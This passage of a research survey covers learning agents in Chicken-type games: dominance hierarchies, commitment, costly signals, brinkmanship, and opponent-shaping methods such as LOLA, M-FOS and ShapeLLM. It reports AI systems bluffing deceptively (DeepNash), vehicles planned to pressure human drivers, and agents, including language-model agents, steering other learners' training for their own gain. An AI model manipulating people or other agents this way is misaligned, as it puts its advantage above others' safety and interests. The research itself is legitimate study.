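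The 300 populations produced 248 different hierarchies. Most appeared only once, and none appeared more than three times. Only 17 of the 248 contained a cycle, in which, say, A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. If each of the fifteen pairs settled its roles independently at random, about 98% of hierarchies would contain a cycle, because only 720 of the 32,768 possible role assignments are strict rankings. An agent that dominates one opponent must therefore be more likely to dominate others too. A plausible reason is that each agent uses the same network against all opponents, so boldness learned against one partly carries over to the rest.

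Each population appears to have settled on its ranking purely by chance. Rachum and colleagues found 231 different strict rankings. If each hierarchy with a cycle appeared once, the other 283 populations had strict rankings, and drawing 283 times at random from the 720 possible rankings would give about 234 different ones.

Rachum and colleagues tested whether the agents needed to recognise one another by replacing the opponent's index number with a random one in a growing share of episodes. They trained ten populations at each of eleven noise levels. Differences in boldness within pairs shrank as the number became less reliable. An agent in the middle of a ranking needs to know whom it is facing, because it has to be bold with some opponents and cautious with others.

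They also tested whether a hierarchy could survive a change of members. They took up to four agents from a trained population, filled the remaining places with untrained ones, and trained only the newcomers. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, a median of 80% of the relationships among the newcomers matched those in the old population, compared with 50% expected by chance. The experienced agents had no direct part in those relationships, but they played hawk against newcomers whose index number had belonged to a subordinate and dove against those whose number had belonged to a superior. A newcomer that usually met doves probably became bolder in general, and then dominated newcomers that had mostly met hawks.

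Rachum and colleagues describe the experienced agents as punishing those that disobey the hierarchy. A subordinate that plays hawk against its superior does usually get −10, but the superior cannot see its opponent's current or past actions and would have played hawk anyway. Its policy works more like a commitment, in that newcomers adapt to an agent whose behaviour is fixed. It is not a threat, because it does not depend on whether the opponent complies. The experimenters fixed this behaviour by not training the experienced agents any further. Nobody knows whether those agents would have kept their ranks if they had continued to learn from a series of meetings with newcomers that lowered their reward.

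Nobody appears to have published a replication. Rachum and colleagues say an earlier model of animal dominance by Leimar gave similar results with simpler learners, although it combined learning with simulated evolution. They used only PPO themselves and warn that other algorithms might behave differently. In preliminary runs with higher learning rates, their agents held a rank for a while and then moved to another.

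### Is the bold agent committed?

The bold agents in these experiments had learned only that their partners yield. In the numerical run, A backed down at first, going straight 51% of the time at the start but only 32% after four updates. It became bolder only after B had become cautious enough that going straight was the better choice. An agent committed to going straight would have done so from the start and made B adapt.

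How the agents get their roles also suggests that symmetry-breaking is the better description. A tiny difference in starting parameters, or finding the reward a little earlier, decides which agent is bold, and the same agent can be bold with one partner and cautious with another. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* shows this with scripted opponents. Its learner, AIξ, plans ahead against a weighted mixture of possible opponents. In repeated Chicken, it yielded to a stubborn opponent but came to dominate a less stubborn one that gave way after two rounds of defection. Two identical copies of AIξ could not settle which should yield until the experimenters gave one a different planning depth. That copy then became dominant.

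The bold agent's learning algorithm largely determines how long the agent would keep going straight if its partner stopped yielding, as a calculation with Hutter's payoffs shows. Suppose the bold agent has learned to go straight, and its partner then goes straight in every round.

| How the bold agent learns | What happens when the partner stops yielding |
|---|---|
| Adjusts its probability directly, step size 0.01 | Falls from 1 to below 1/2 after 2 updates |
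| Keeps a running estimate of each action's reward, learning rate 0.1 | First swerves after 2 crashes |
| The same, learning rate 0.01 | First swerves after 16 crashes |
| Adjusts the log-odds of going straight, step size 0.01, starting at 99% | Falls to 1/2 after about 360 updates |
| The same, starting at 99.9% | Falls to 1/2 after about 3,400 updates |

The second and third rows assume that the agent has correctly learned that going straight earns 40 and swerving earns 30 against a partner that yields. It switches to swerving once repeated losses of 30 pull the first estimate below the second. The last two rows are closest to how most neural network policies learn. Such a policy adjusts an internal score and converts it into a probability, and when the probability is close to 1, changing the score barely changes the probability. The gradient is therefore multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*), which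 is 0.25 at even odds but about 0.001 at 99.9%.

So an agent can become stubborn simply by winning for a long time. Each additional nine in its probability of going straight makes it roughly ten times slower to yield. Bouteiller and colleagues give a similar explanation for why their agents became stuck near fixed strategies in rock-paper-scissors. A stubborn agent could do a great deal of damage before it yielded, and its partner might not be able to tell it from a committed one. But it would still be learning to yield, and a larger step size would make it yield sooner.

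Learning agents sometimes act at random to explore, so existing experiments already contain very short tests of persistence. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of anti-coordinated patterns in snowdrift game by reinforcement learning*, studied such agents in populations of 10,000 on a lattice, each playing a form of Chicken with its neighbours. An agent received 1 + *b* for going straight against a neighbour that swerved, 1 if both swerved, 1 − *b* for swerving alone and 0 for a crash. The agents kept running estimates of each action's long-term value and chose at random 1% of the time.

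On a square lattice with four neighbours each, the agents often formed checkerboard patterns, with every bold agent surrounded by cautious ones. Occasionally a cautious agent went straight at random, and its bold neighbours earned less that round. Ding and colleagues derived a condition for the pattern to survive such a disturbance, which for this lattice reduces to *b* ≥ *α*/(4 − *α*), where *α* is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1, the bold agents hold their course if *b* is at least 0.026. At 0.9, *b* must be at least 0.29, because the agents react so strongly to a single bad round. The simulations broadly agreed with the theory, with exceptions when agents learned very fast or gave a lot of weight to future rewards. But the condition assumes that only one of a bold agent's four neighbours deviates, and only once, before everyone returns to their old role. It does not cover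 a bold agent whose only partner repeatedly refuses to yield.

Each experiment would need a different test. The agents on the grid can see each other, so Reddi and Vinnicombe could use the test with frozen weights and an unyielding partner. That test wouldn't work for the agents in the pecking orders, because they see only an index number and a frozen hawk would keep playing hawk whatever its opponent did. Rachum and colleagues would have to let the hawk keep learning while a former subordinate refused to yield, and count how many crashes it took to change the hawk's behaviour.

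## How can an agent show that it will not back down, and do learners do so?

Any agent can say "I won't back down", so an opponent has little reason to believe it. Suppose a prize is worth 10 to a resolute player and 4 to an irresolute one, and only the player knows which kind it is. If the claim made opponents yield, both kinds of player would make it, so opponents would learn nothing from it and stop yielding.

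### Paying to be believed

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) analyses two ways for a leader to convince others that they will not back down. The leader can sink costs by paying for an action, such as mobilising troops, whatever happens next. Or the leader can tie their own hands by arranging to suffer a penalty only if they back down. A public promise ties a leader's hands if voters punish leaders who break their word. Tying hands is a form of the commitment that Schelling described. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) links it to the United States' need in the 1950s to make credible threats to defend its global interests.

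Suppose an opponent's yielding is worth 10 to a resolute player and 4 to an irresolute one. If a display of resolve lowers the player's payoff by 5, a resolute player still gains 5 when the opponent yields, but an irresolute player loses 1. Only the resolute player makes the display, so the opponent can believe it. If the display lowers the payoff by 3, an irresolute player gains 1, so both make it and the opponent learns nothing. The display separates the two only if the reduction is between 4 and 10.

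Tying hands works differently. It gives an irresolute player a reason to act as if it were resolute, but doesn't reveal who is resolute. Suppose the opponent doesn't yield, and a player who fights wins the prize half the time and loses 4 in the fighting. A fight is then worth 5 − 4 = 1 to a resolute player and 2 − 4 = −2 to an irresolute one, while backing down is worth 0, so an irresolute player would back down. But if it has arranged to lose 5 by backing down, it prefers to fight, since losing 2 is better than losing 5.

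To compare the two signals, suppose that half of all players are resolute and that one opponent in five never yields. The others yield to anyone they expect to fight.

| | Display costing 5 | Penalty of 5 for backing down |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute player's expected payoff | 3.2 | 8.2 |
| Irresolute player's expected payoff | 0, making no display | 2.8 |
| Chance of a fight | 10% | 20% |

Both kinds of player do better by tying their hands, because they lose nothing when the opponent yields. But irresolute players then end up in fights they would otherwise have avoided. In Fearon's model, too, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Leaders in the model never bluff with either signal, and Fearon found it puzzling that real leaders sometimes do.

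Some signals work in both ways. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that mobilising troops is costly and also puts a country in a better position to win a war. They ask how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, but two of the problems they describe also apply to promises to stand firm. First, the penalty for breaking the promise has to exceed the gain from breaking it. In the example above, any penalty over 2 is enough, because an irresolute player saves 2 by backing down. Second, the standard models assume a player's character never changes, while governments change their leaders and leaders change their minds. A learning agent can change with every update, so a display it made earlier in training may be poor evidence of what it will do now.

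The agents in the hawk-dove experiments all had the same payoffs, so they had no private resolve to signal. To test whether learners discover costly signals, a researcher could tell each agent privately at the start of an episode whether the prize is worth 10 or 4, and give it an action that visibly destroys 5 of its own reward. Two independent learners would probably have trouble discovering that this action can serve as a signal. An agent that values the prize at 10 gets 10 if its partner yields and 1 if they fight, so the action raises its expected reward only if it makes the partner at least 56 percentage points more likely to yield. An untrained partner ignores the action, so early training would teach the agent to stop using it, perhaps before the partner had learned to respond.

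### A reputation for obstinacy

A player can also try to prove its resolve by holding out. *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (Pei and Vairo, 2023) builds on a model by Abreu and Gul (2000), in which two players each demand a share of a surplus, then wait for each other to concede. Most players are rational, but a few are obstinate and never accept less than they demanded. Since neither player can tell which kind it is facing, a rational player can gain by imitating an obstinate one.

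Suppose that both demand 60% of the surplus, that waiting reduces its value by 10% a day, and that 1% of players are obstinate. A player who concedes gets 0.4 and one who wins gets 0.6. For a rational player to be willing to wait, the opponent must concede at a daily rate *μ* that makes up for the delay:

0.2*μ* = 0.1 × 0.4, so *μ* = 0.2.

Each day without a concession makes it more likely that the opponent is obstinate. This probability starts at 1% and grows in proportion to e^(0.2*t*), reaching 7% after ten days and 100% after 23, by which time every rational player has conceded. The first concession comes after about two and a half days on average. Each rational player expects a payoff of 0.4, which is what it would get by conceding at the start, so the delay destroys a fifth of the surplus.

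Greedy demands make it harder to seem obstinate. Suppose A demands 80% and B still demands 60%. B would get only 20% by conceding, so a small chance that A will concede is enough to keep it waiting. In equilibrium, A therefore concedes at half B's rate. This makes A's resistance less surprising and so weaker evidence of obstinacy, and A's reputation for obstinacy grows half as fast as B's. For both reputations to reach certainty at the same time, A has to concede at the start with probability 90%. If only one player in 10,000 is obstinate, this probability rises to 99%.

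This is why the delay nearly disappears in Abreu and Gul's model when obstinate players are very rare and players can choose their demands. Pei and Vairo show that the delay can return when a seller's production cost is private. A seller with high costs would lose money by accepting a low offer, so its refusal is credible. This gives a low-cost seller a reason to pretend that its costs are high, although delay makes pretending costly.

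In a contest where holding out risks disaster, the pressure to yield comes from that risk rather than from the losses caused by delay. Two obstinate players will eventually reach disaster, and rational players who imitate them will sometimes reach it too. Learning agents might come to imitate obstinate players without any notion of reputation. If a few partners never yield, an agent that remembers earlier rounds could learn that a partner who has resisted for a long time will probably keep resisting, and so yield sooner. Every other agent would then benefit from resisting. A researcher could test this by putting a few scripted agents that never yield into a population of learners and measuring whether the learners hold out longer.

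### Seeming irrational

A player who would lose too much by carrying out a threat may try to seem irrational enough to do it anyway. President Nixon told his chief of staff that he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he might do anything to end the Vietnam War. In October 1969 his administration put American forces on a global alert, and bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew near the Soviet border for three days. The Soviet leader, Brezhnev, may not have understood the message behind the flights, and North Vietnam did not give in.

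Even an opponent who believes the act may see little reason to yield, because a leader who might start a war in a rage could also do so after getting what he asked for. In the earlier example of a single demand in Chicken, if A is so erratic that disaster is equally likely whether B yields or refuses, B does better to refuse unless disaster is certain.

The player therefore has to seem irrational when refused but reliable otherwise, which is difficult. Random exploration makes a learning agent unpredictable, but it does not create this impression because the random actions are just as likely after its partner complies as after its partner refuses.

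### Speed and distance as signals

Drivers and pedestrians show their resolve by how they approach each other. Engineers became interested in this because a vehicle that always stops for people is easy to exploit. *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and colleagues, 2018) describes an autonomous minibus that ran for several weeks in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. Once people learned that it stopped for any obstacle, pedestrians and other vehicles regularly pushed in front of it, some pedestrians just for fun.

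Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018) proposed a model called Sequential Chicken in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*. A vehicle and a pedestrian approach the same crossing point along lines of squares. On every turn, both simultaneously choose whether to move one square or two. If one moves a single square while the other moves two, the faster one gets ahead and crosses first. If they keep making the same choice, they stay level and eventually collide. Fox and colleagues found that when position is the only signal, optimal behaviour for both must include some chance of a collision.

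A simplified version shows how large this chance is. Suppose that yielding costs one second, crossing first costs nothing, and a crash is as bad as losing *C* seconds. Let *W* be the number of seconds each player expects to lose if they are still level after this turn, and let *p* be the probability that each yields. A player who yields expects to lose *pW* + (1 − *p*), and one who goes fast expects to lose (1 − *p*)*W*. These are equal when

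*p* = (*W* − 1)/(2*W* − 1).

On the last turn, *W* equals *C*, and working backwards from there gives *W* for each earlier turn. In the table, *C* is 100 and there are ten turns.

| Turns left | Chance that each yields | Chance that they are still level | Chance of a crash from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6% | 100% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 22% | 86% | 0.6% |
| 6 | 42% | 31% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 48% | 8% | 6% |
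| 2 | 49% | 2% | 25% |
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 50% |

With enough turns, the overall chance of a crash is 1/(2*C* − 1), here one in 199. This is the formula for the war of attrition, *V*/(*V* + 2*D*), with *V* equal to 1 and *D* to 99. As in that contest, the players gain nothing by competing, since each expects to lose about one second, the same as by yielding at once.

Each player becomes more cautious as the crossing point gets closer, yet the risk of staying in the contest keeps rising. Measuring only how often an agent goes fast would not show this. When the approach creates the danger, a test for brinkmanship needs to measure the chance of a crash if the agent carries on, and compare agents by the risk at which they yield.

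### Do people and vehicles behave this way?

Camara and colleagues first had sixteen people play Sequential Chicken in pairs as a board game. Each pair played three games with instructions to cross quickly and avoid a collision. They then played three more in which the first to cross won two chocolates and the second won one, but neither won any if they collided. They collided more often when playing for chocolate. Their choices also implied that they cared more about saving time than about avoiding a crash, perhaps because people playing a board game want to win. Camara and Fox (2020) report in *Game Theory For Self-Driving Cars* that people were more cautious in virtual reality, where they often let a simulated car go first.

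In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested the model on a real vehicle. Twenty-seven people each crossed its path twenty times. For safety, the vehicle never exceeded 0.2 metres per second, the pedestrians had to take very small steps, and a passenger could cut the power at any moment. The vehicle's controller calculated the equilibrium in advance, counting a crash as a loss of 100 seconds, and then chose randomly between full and half speed using the equilibrium probabilities. It did not learn from the encounters or keep a record of earlier turns, so it could not build a reputation or punish anyone for pushing in.

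In 572 of the recorded moments, the two were on course to arrive at the crossing point together. Pedestrians eventually went first in 57% of these cases. They became more likely to yield as they approached, much as the model predicts. But almost everyone yielded within the last metre, where the model predicts that only about half would.

The vehicle hit nobody in the 540 crossings, but the passenger made three emergency stops. The pedestrians involved said afterwards that they had been testing the passenger. Because the passenger would have stopped the vehicle before any collision, the absence of collisions is weak evidence of how safe the controller would be on its own.

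The pedestrians behaved as though a crash were only as bad as losing 3 seconds. Soni and Fox expected people to value avoiding a real collision at something like millions of seconds. The pedestrians knew that a slow vehicle with a safety operator was unlikely to hurt them, so they may have been responding mainly to the discomfort of a near miss. That possibility suggests a threat that hurts nobody, in which the worst outcome is a near miss. If a near miss feels as bad as losing 3 seconds, the formula gives one near miss in every five contests, for an average loss of 0.6 seconds. This is close to the average loss of 0.5 seconds from a one-in-199 chance of a crash as bad as losing 100 seconds. Camara and colleagues suggested horns and water jets for the same purpose.

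### Cars that edge forward

Other researchers have built cars that plan how to influence people. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) estimated a reward function for human drivers using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behavior. The car then chose its actions by predicting how a driver with that reward function would respond. It merged in front of people to make them slow down, and at intersections it backed up slightly to get them to go first. A later version, in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), also used its actions to find out what kind of driver it was facing. It inched forward at an intersection to see whether it could go through.

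The car learned its model of the human driver from data and used it to calculate these manoeuvres, so they were neither individually programmed nor discovered by trial and error. The result depends on the objective the designer gives the car. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) compares a selfish car with one that also takes into account the inconvenience it causes. The selfish car merged with a small gap and made the human brake, while the courteous car slowed down and merged behind.

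Inching forward resembles brinkmanship, since the car raises the risk a little and watches the response. But if the car backs off whenever the other driver keeps coming, it is bluffing, and people can learn that. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022) reports an online experiment in which people repeatedly met a car that used an existing game-theoretic planner to make them slow down. On a highway and at an intersection, people passed the car significantly more often by the last encounter than at first. At a roundabout, the change was not statistically significant.

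*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) traces this loss of influence to planners that assume people will always react in the same way. The paper's robot estimates the person's current strategy and how its own actions will change that strategy later. In two experiments, with 11 people and a drone and with 20 people driving a simulated car, it kept its influence over more than 25 encounters better than earlier methods did. The robot learns about the person during the contest, but it plans its actions rather than learning them. Keeping influence is also different from showing resolve, because a robot may keep its influence by varying its behaviour unpredictably, without ever being willing to risk a collision.

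### Deceptive displays learned from scratch

Agents can learn misleading displays entirely through self-play. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) trained an agent called DeepNash without examples of human play. In Stratego, each player has 40 pieces, whose ranks are hidden from the opponent until they meet in an attack, and tries to capture the opponent's flag. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against expert human players online.

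In one game, DeepNash chased the opponent's 8, a strong piece, with a hidden scout, ranked only 2. The opponent apparently took the scout for a 10, the strongest piece, and attacked it with the spy, the one piece that can capture a 10 by attacking it. The opponent lost its spy to the scout. In another game, DeepNash moved its 10 in a way that made it look weak, and the opponent lost an 8 by attacking it.

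DeepNash was rewarded only for the results of its games, so its bluffing was emergent. Perolat and colleagues caution that they use words such as "deception" because a human observer would naturally describe the moves that way. Their examples show that the agent can bluff, but not how often it does. DeepNash was also trained with a method designed to approach an equilibrium, unlike the independent learners that settle into fixed roles in Chicken.

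DeepNash's play in Stratego is good evidence that learning agents can misrepresent their strength, but not that they will run a shared risk to show resolve. Stratego is a zero-sum game, in which one player's loss is always the other's gain, so an opponent who correctly calls a bluff benefits. In Chicken, an opponent who resists may bring disaster on both players, even if it correctly judged that the other player would prefer to yield.

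None of these systems learned from scratch to raise a shared risk in steps. The vehicle in Soni and Fox's experiment followed a calculated strategy, and DeepNash learned its displays in a game without shared risk. Training agents on Sequential Chicken would combine learning with shared risk, but two independent learners that always play each other would probably settle into fixed roles again. One would go fast every time and the other would slow down on the first turn, so the danger would never build up.

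Brinkmanship seems more likely to emerge if agents lose different amounts in a crash, know only their own losses, and keep meeting unfamiliar partners. An agent would then have a reason to hold out for a turn or two, because a partner with more to lose might yield first.

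## What happens when agents try to steer each other's learning?

An independent learner adapts to its partner's current behaviour. In Chicken, a partner that took this into account could keep going straight, accept a few crashes, and wait for the learner to start swerving. Opponent shaping means learning while accounting for how one's own behaviour changes what the other agent learns. A shaper usually beats an independent learner at Chicken. When two shapers meet, the result depends heavily on the method, and with some methods both end up going straight every time.

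### How LOLA works

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced LOLA, the method that most later work builds on. Let *θ*ₐ and *θ*ᵦ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and *V*ₐ and *V*ᵦ their expected payoffs. If A is an independent learner, it changes *θ*ₐ in the direction that increases *V*ₐ(*θ*ₐ, *θ*ᵦ) fastest. If A uses LOLA, it increases

*V*ₐ(*θ*ₐ, *θ*ᵦ + *η*∇ᵦ*V*ᵦ(*θ*ₐ, *θ*ᵦ)).

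The second argument is B's parameters after one more step of ordinary gradient learning. The look-ahead rate, *η*, is the size of the step that A assumes B will take. A has to know B's parameters and payoffs to calculate this.

B's next step depends on what A does, so *θ*ₐ appears twice in the expression. Differentiating it gives three terms, plus smaller ones that the first-order version of LOLA ignores. Hutter calls the second term "anticipate" and the third "shape". The last column of the table uses Hutter's payoffs for Chicken, with both agents going straight half the time and a look-ahead rate of 0.01. A positive number means the term pushes A towards going straight.

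| Term | Formula | Push on A |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ∇ₐ*V*ₐ | −10 |
| Anticipate | *η* ∇ᵦ*V*ᵦ ∇ᵦ∇ₐ*V*ₐ | +4 |
| Shape | *η* ∇ᵦ*V*ₐ ∇ₐ∇ᵦ*V*ᵦ | +20 |

The ordinary term is A's gain from going straight, 10 − 40*q*, where *q* is the probability that B goes straight. It is negative here because *q* is above 0.25. The anticipate term adjusts for how B will change *q*. B will lower *q* by 0.1 to improve its own payoff, which raises A's gain from going straight by 4.

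The shape term rewards A for changing where B is heading. If A raises its own probability of going straight, *p*, B's next step will be more cautious by 0.4 for each unit of *p*. Each unit of *q* costs A 50 at this point, so the extra caution is worth 0.4 × 50 = 20. The three terms add up to +14, so a LOLA agent becomes bolder in a position where an independent learner would become more cautious. At any other point, the total push on A is

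10 − 40*q* + *η*(1600*p* − 400) + *η*(1600*p* + 1200).

If A uses LOLA and B is an independent learner, both with a step size of 0.01, then after three updates A always goes straight and B always swerves. A wins even if it starts at 0.3 and B at 0.5. Two independent learners starting there would end up with B going straight.

### When both agents assume that the other will yield

When both agents use LOLA, starting at 0.51 and 0.49, they become bolder with every update, and after six updates both always go straight. They crash every round, and further training doesn't help. The ordinary term is now −30, which on its own would quickly make them swerve, but the anticipate term is +12 and the shape term is +28, so the total is still +10. Each agent calculates its update as if the other were about to go straight only 70% of the time, which never happens because the other is making the same calculation.

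A LOLA agent can be just as persistent against a partner that never yields. With a look-ahead rate of 0.01, an agent that already goes straight more than 69% of the time will keep increasing that rate against such a partner. An independent learner with the same step size would go straight less than 50% of the time after two updates. The LOLA agent would therefore pass a test for commitment even if training continued, but only because it keeps making the same false prediction about its partner.

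Whether this happens depends on the look-ahead rate. In this simplified game, two agents that both go straight will keep doing so if the rate is above the threshold in the next table.

| Learner | Terms it uses | Mutual harm persists above |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learner | Ordinary | Never |
| Original LOLA | Ordinary and shape | 0.011 |
| LOLA as Hutter defines it | All three | 0.0075 |
| Look Ahead | Ordinary and anticipate | 0.025 |
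| SOS | All three, with the shape term limited | 0.025 |

Letcher and colleagues proposed Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) in 2018 to correct what they called LOLA's "arrogant behavior". They found this behavior in a game where two players choose numbers, *x* and *y*. The first player's payoff is −(*x* + *y*)² + 2*x* and the second's is −(*x* + *y*)² + 2*y*, so each wants a high number for itself but a low total. Independent learners settle at a total of 1, for a combined payoff of 0. With a look-ahead rate of 0.1, LOLA learners settle at a total of 1.31, for a combined payoff of −0.82, because each raises its own number, assuming the other will lower its number in response.

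*LOQA* (2024) describes SOS as an interpolation between LOLA and Look Ahead, which has better guarantees of convergence. At every update, SOS multiplies the shape term by a factor between 0 and 1, chosen so that the term can never reverse the direction given by the other two.

In Chicken this protects the agents only when the look-ahead rate is low. Suppose both agents always go straight. At a rate of 0.01, the ordinary and anticipate terms add up to −18, so SOS limits the shape term and both agents start to swerve. At a rate of 0.03, each agent assumes that the other's probability of going straight is about to fall from 1 to 0.1. Going straight would be the best reply to that change, and the first two terms add up to +6. The shape term also favours going straight, so SOS does not limit it. Hutter likewise explains that SOS fails because its safeguard compares the shape term with a direction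 that already includes an incorrect prediction about the other agent.

### Agents that can read each other's policies

Hutter tested these methods on agents that are transparent to each other, meaning each can predict how the other will act against it. If both always acted on a prediction, they would predict each other's predictions forever, so each must act without one at least once in a thousand times. Four probabilities describe an agent's policy. The first is how often it acts on a prediction, and the others are how often it swerves when it has no prediction, when it predicts the other will swerve, and when it predicts the other will go straight.

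All four probabilities started near one half. The agents made 1,000 updates with a step size of 1, and Hutter repeated each pairing 100 times. The table shows the row agent's average payoff in a single round at the end of training when both agents used LOLA. These agents adjust log-odds instead of probabilities, which is why the look-ahead rates are much higher than in the simplified game.

| Look-ahead rate | Against 1 | Against 3 | Against 10 | Against 30 |
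|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5 | 9.8 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
| 3 | 33.0 | 21.2 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.9 | 9.8 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 29.4 | 19.7 |

An agent that looks further ahead than its partner can score much higher than the average of 20 that two independent learners get. When one agent had a rate of 3 and its partner a rate of 1, the first averaged 33.0 and the second 9.8. If no pair crashed and every agent ended with a fixed action, the agent with the higher rate won about 72 of the 100 runs and lost about 14, and both agents swerved in the other 14.

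But looking too far ahead is a serious disadvantage. Agents with rates of 10 and 30 lost almost every run against agents with rates of 1 and 3. Hutter suggests that agents with high rates extrapolate the other agent's current direction of learning too far for the prediction to be accurate. Another reason may be that the shape term shrinks when an agent predicts that its partner will have yielded completely after the next step, since nothing the agent does could then make the partner yield more.

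The results for SOS are similar in that an agent with a rate of 1 got exactly 0 against one with a rate of 3. The winner had learned to stop predicting its partner and go straight unconditionally, which Hutter compares to throwing the steering wheel out of the window. This is closer to commitment than anything the independent learners did, because the agent could have reacted to its partner but learned not to, and SOS took the effect on the partner's learning into account. But the partner always gave way in the end, and Hutter did not test how the agent would respond to one that refused.

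When both agents used the same rate, they usually ended up in fixed roles. At some intermediate rates, two LOLA agents were most likely to both swerve, but the averages of 22.5 and 21.2 in the table are barely above 20. Two SOS agents did not do significantly better than independent learners at any rate. Hutter also had agents without predictions play the game repeatedly, remembering the previous round. Both swerved more often in the repeated game, over a wide range of look-ahead rates.

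None of these pairings crashed often. Crashes became frequent when Hutter switched to the first-order versions of LOLA and SOS, the versions their inventors had proposed. With these, both agents learned to go straight at high look-ahead rates.

A calculation with one log-odds parameter per agent shows why the approximation matters. Suppose both agents start with a 0.5 probability of going straight and a look-ahead rate of 10. The exact formula predicts that B will almost always swerve after its next step, and moves A's probability of going straight to 0.92. The first-order formula extends the current slope in a straight line, so it in effect predicts that B's probability will fall from 0.5 to −5.75. This impossible value greatly overstates how much A would gain by going straight more often, and the first update moves A's log-odds from 0 to 372. A's probability of going straight is then so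 close to 1 that the gradient vanishes. If B has made the same update, both agents are stuck going straight. Hutter's agents have four parameters, so the numbers would differ, but the error is of the same kind.

### Does it help to model the other agent correctly?

LOLA's prediction is wrong when two LOLA agents meet, because each treats the other as an independent learner. If both agents correct for this by assuming that the other uses LOLA, their predictions are still wrong, because neither is using plain LOLA any more. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, studied what happens when agents repeat this correction indefinitely. They call two agents' update rules consistent if each agent's update is correct given the update that the other actually makes.

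Repeating the correction doesn't always lead to consistent rules. In Chicken, it made the agents' predictions worse when the look-ahead rate exceeded a threshold somewhere between 0.01 and 0.05. COLA therefore trains a neural network for each agent that takes both agents' parameters and outputs an update. Training reduces the difference between the update each agent assumes the other will make and the update the other's network outputs.

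Willi and colleagues tested this in a single round of Chicken in which both agents get 0 if they swerve and −100 if they crash. If only one swerves, it gets −1 and the other gets 1. At high look-ahead rates, agents using first-order LOLA or SOS crashed, while agents using COLA swerved.

Consistency doesn't seem to be the reason, however. Agents also swerved when they used exact LOLA, LOLA with a few rounds of correction, or competitive gradient descent, which has no shape term. At a look-ahead rate of 0.5, Willi and colleagues measured an inconsistency of 0.03 for COLA, 475 for SOS, 2,330 for competitive gradient descent and 4,320 for LOLA with three rounds of correction. The last two methods were much less consistent than SOS, yet agents using them swerved. The two methods whose agents crashed both use the first-order approximation. This agrees with Hutter's results, although in his experiments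 agents using the exact formula mostly settled into fixed roles.

Willi and colleagues also proved that consistency does not eliminate arrogance. In the game with *x* and *y*, even consistent rules can push the players away from the total that independent learners would settle on. COLA trains both agents' update rules together, so each rule is consistent only with the one it trained with. This is a problem in practice because a rival developer's agent would probably use a different rule.

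### Learning to shape by trial and error

LOLA looks only one step ahead and needs a formula for how the other agent learns. M-FOS, introduced in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), instead treats the other agent's entire course of learning as a game. In each move of this larger game, M-FOS chooses a policy for the next episode. After the episode, the other agent updates its policy, and M-FOS observes both policies before choosing again. Ordinary reinforcement learning or a genetic algorithm finds the strategy that earns the most over 100 such moves.

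Lu and colleagues used the same payoffs for Chicken as Willi and colleagues. The table gives the average score of the row agent.

| | Against independent learner | Against LOLA | Against M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learner | 0.00 | −0.97 | −1.03 |
| LOLA | 0.94 | −85.96 | 0.87 |
| M-FOS | 0.97 | −0.94 | −0.01 |

Both shapers scored almost as high as possible against an independent learner. With these payoffs, two agents' scores add up to zero unless they crash, so the crash rate can be calculated from their scores. An M-FOS agent and an independent learner crashed in about 0.03% of rounds, while two LOLA agents crashed in 86%. Lu and colleagues report that after a single update, a LOLA agent usually went straight with high probability, whatever its partner did.

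Two M-FOS agents crashed in about 0.01% of rounds. Their scores of −0.01 could mean that both swerved or that they took opposite roles, since either would average out to zero. The result also depended on the training schedule. Lu and colleagues warn that two M-FOS agents learning against each other from scratch would be unstable and very sensitive to their starting points, so they first trained M-FOS against independent learners only, then gradually replaced those with other M-FOS agents. Agents from two developers would not normally share such a schedule.

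The outcome between M-FOS and LOLA depended on which moved first. M-FOS had to start with a random policy, and by the time it could change policy, the LOLA agent was already going straight, so M-FOS did better to yield. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS choose its starting policy as well, it averaged 0.5 and LOLA averaged −1.5. The two agents crashed in about one round in 200, so the LOLA agent could be made to yield.

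The 86% crash rate is hard to reconcile with the results in *COLA*, where exact LOLA agents swerved. Lu and colleagues give the exact formula for LOLA, not the first-order one, and use the same payoffs, yet their agents crashed. The papers may have used different look-ahead rates or starting points, but neither explains the discrepancy. It is therefore too early to say that the exact formula prevents mutual harm.

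### Language models as shapers

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) extended the idea to language models with a method called ShapeLLM. Both agents were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. In each round, each agent received a prompt listing the payoffs and both agents' actions from the previous round, and replied with a single letter for its action. In Chicken, the agents got 2 each if both swerved and −5 each if they crashed. If only one swerved, it got 1 and the other got 3.

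One agent was an independent learner that updated its weights after every game of 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, updated only after five such games, to increase its total reward over all five. Its prompt also included a running count of how often each outcome had occurred across those games, so it could see the other agent's behaviour change.

Two independent learners averaged 2.00 each in Chicken, because every run ended with one going straight and the other swerving. When one agent was a shaper, it won every run, averaging 2.98 to its opponent's 1.01, almost exactly the 3 and 1 of the shaper's preferred equilibrium. Early in training, the shaper sharply reduced how often it swerved, and the other agent adapted.

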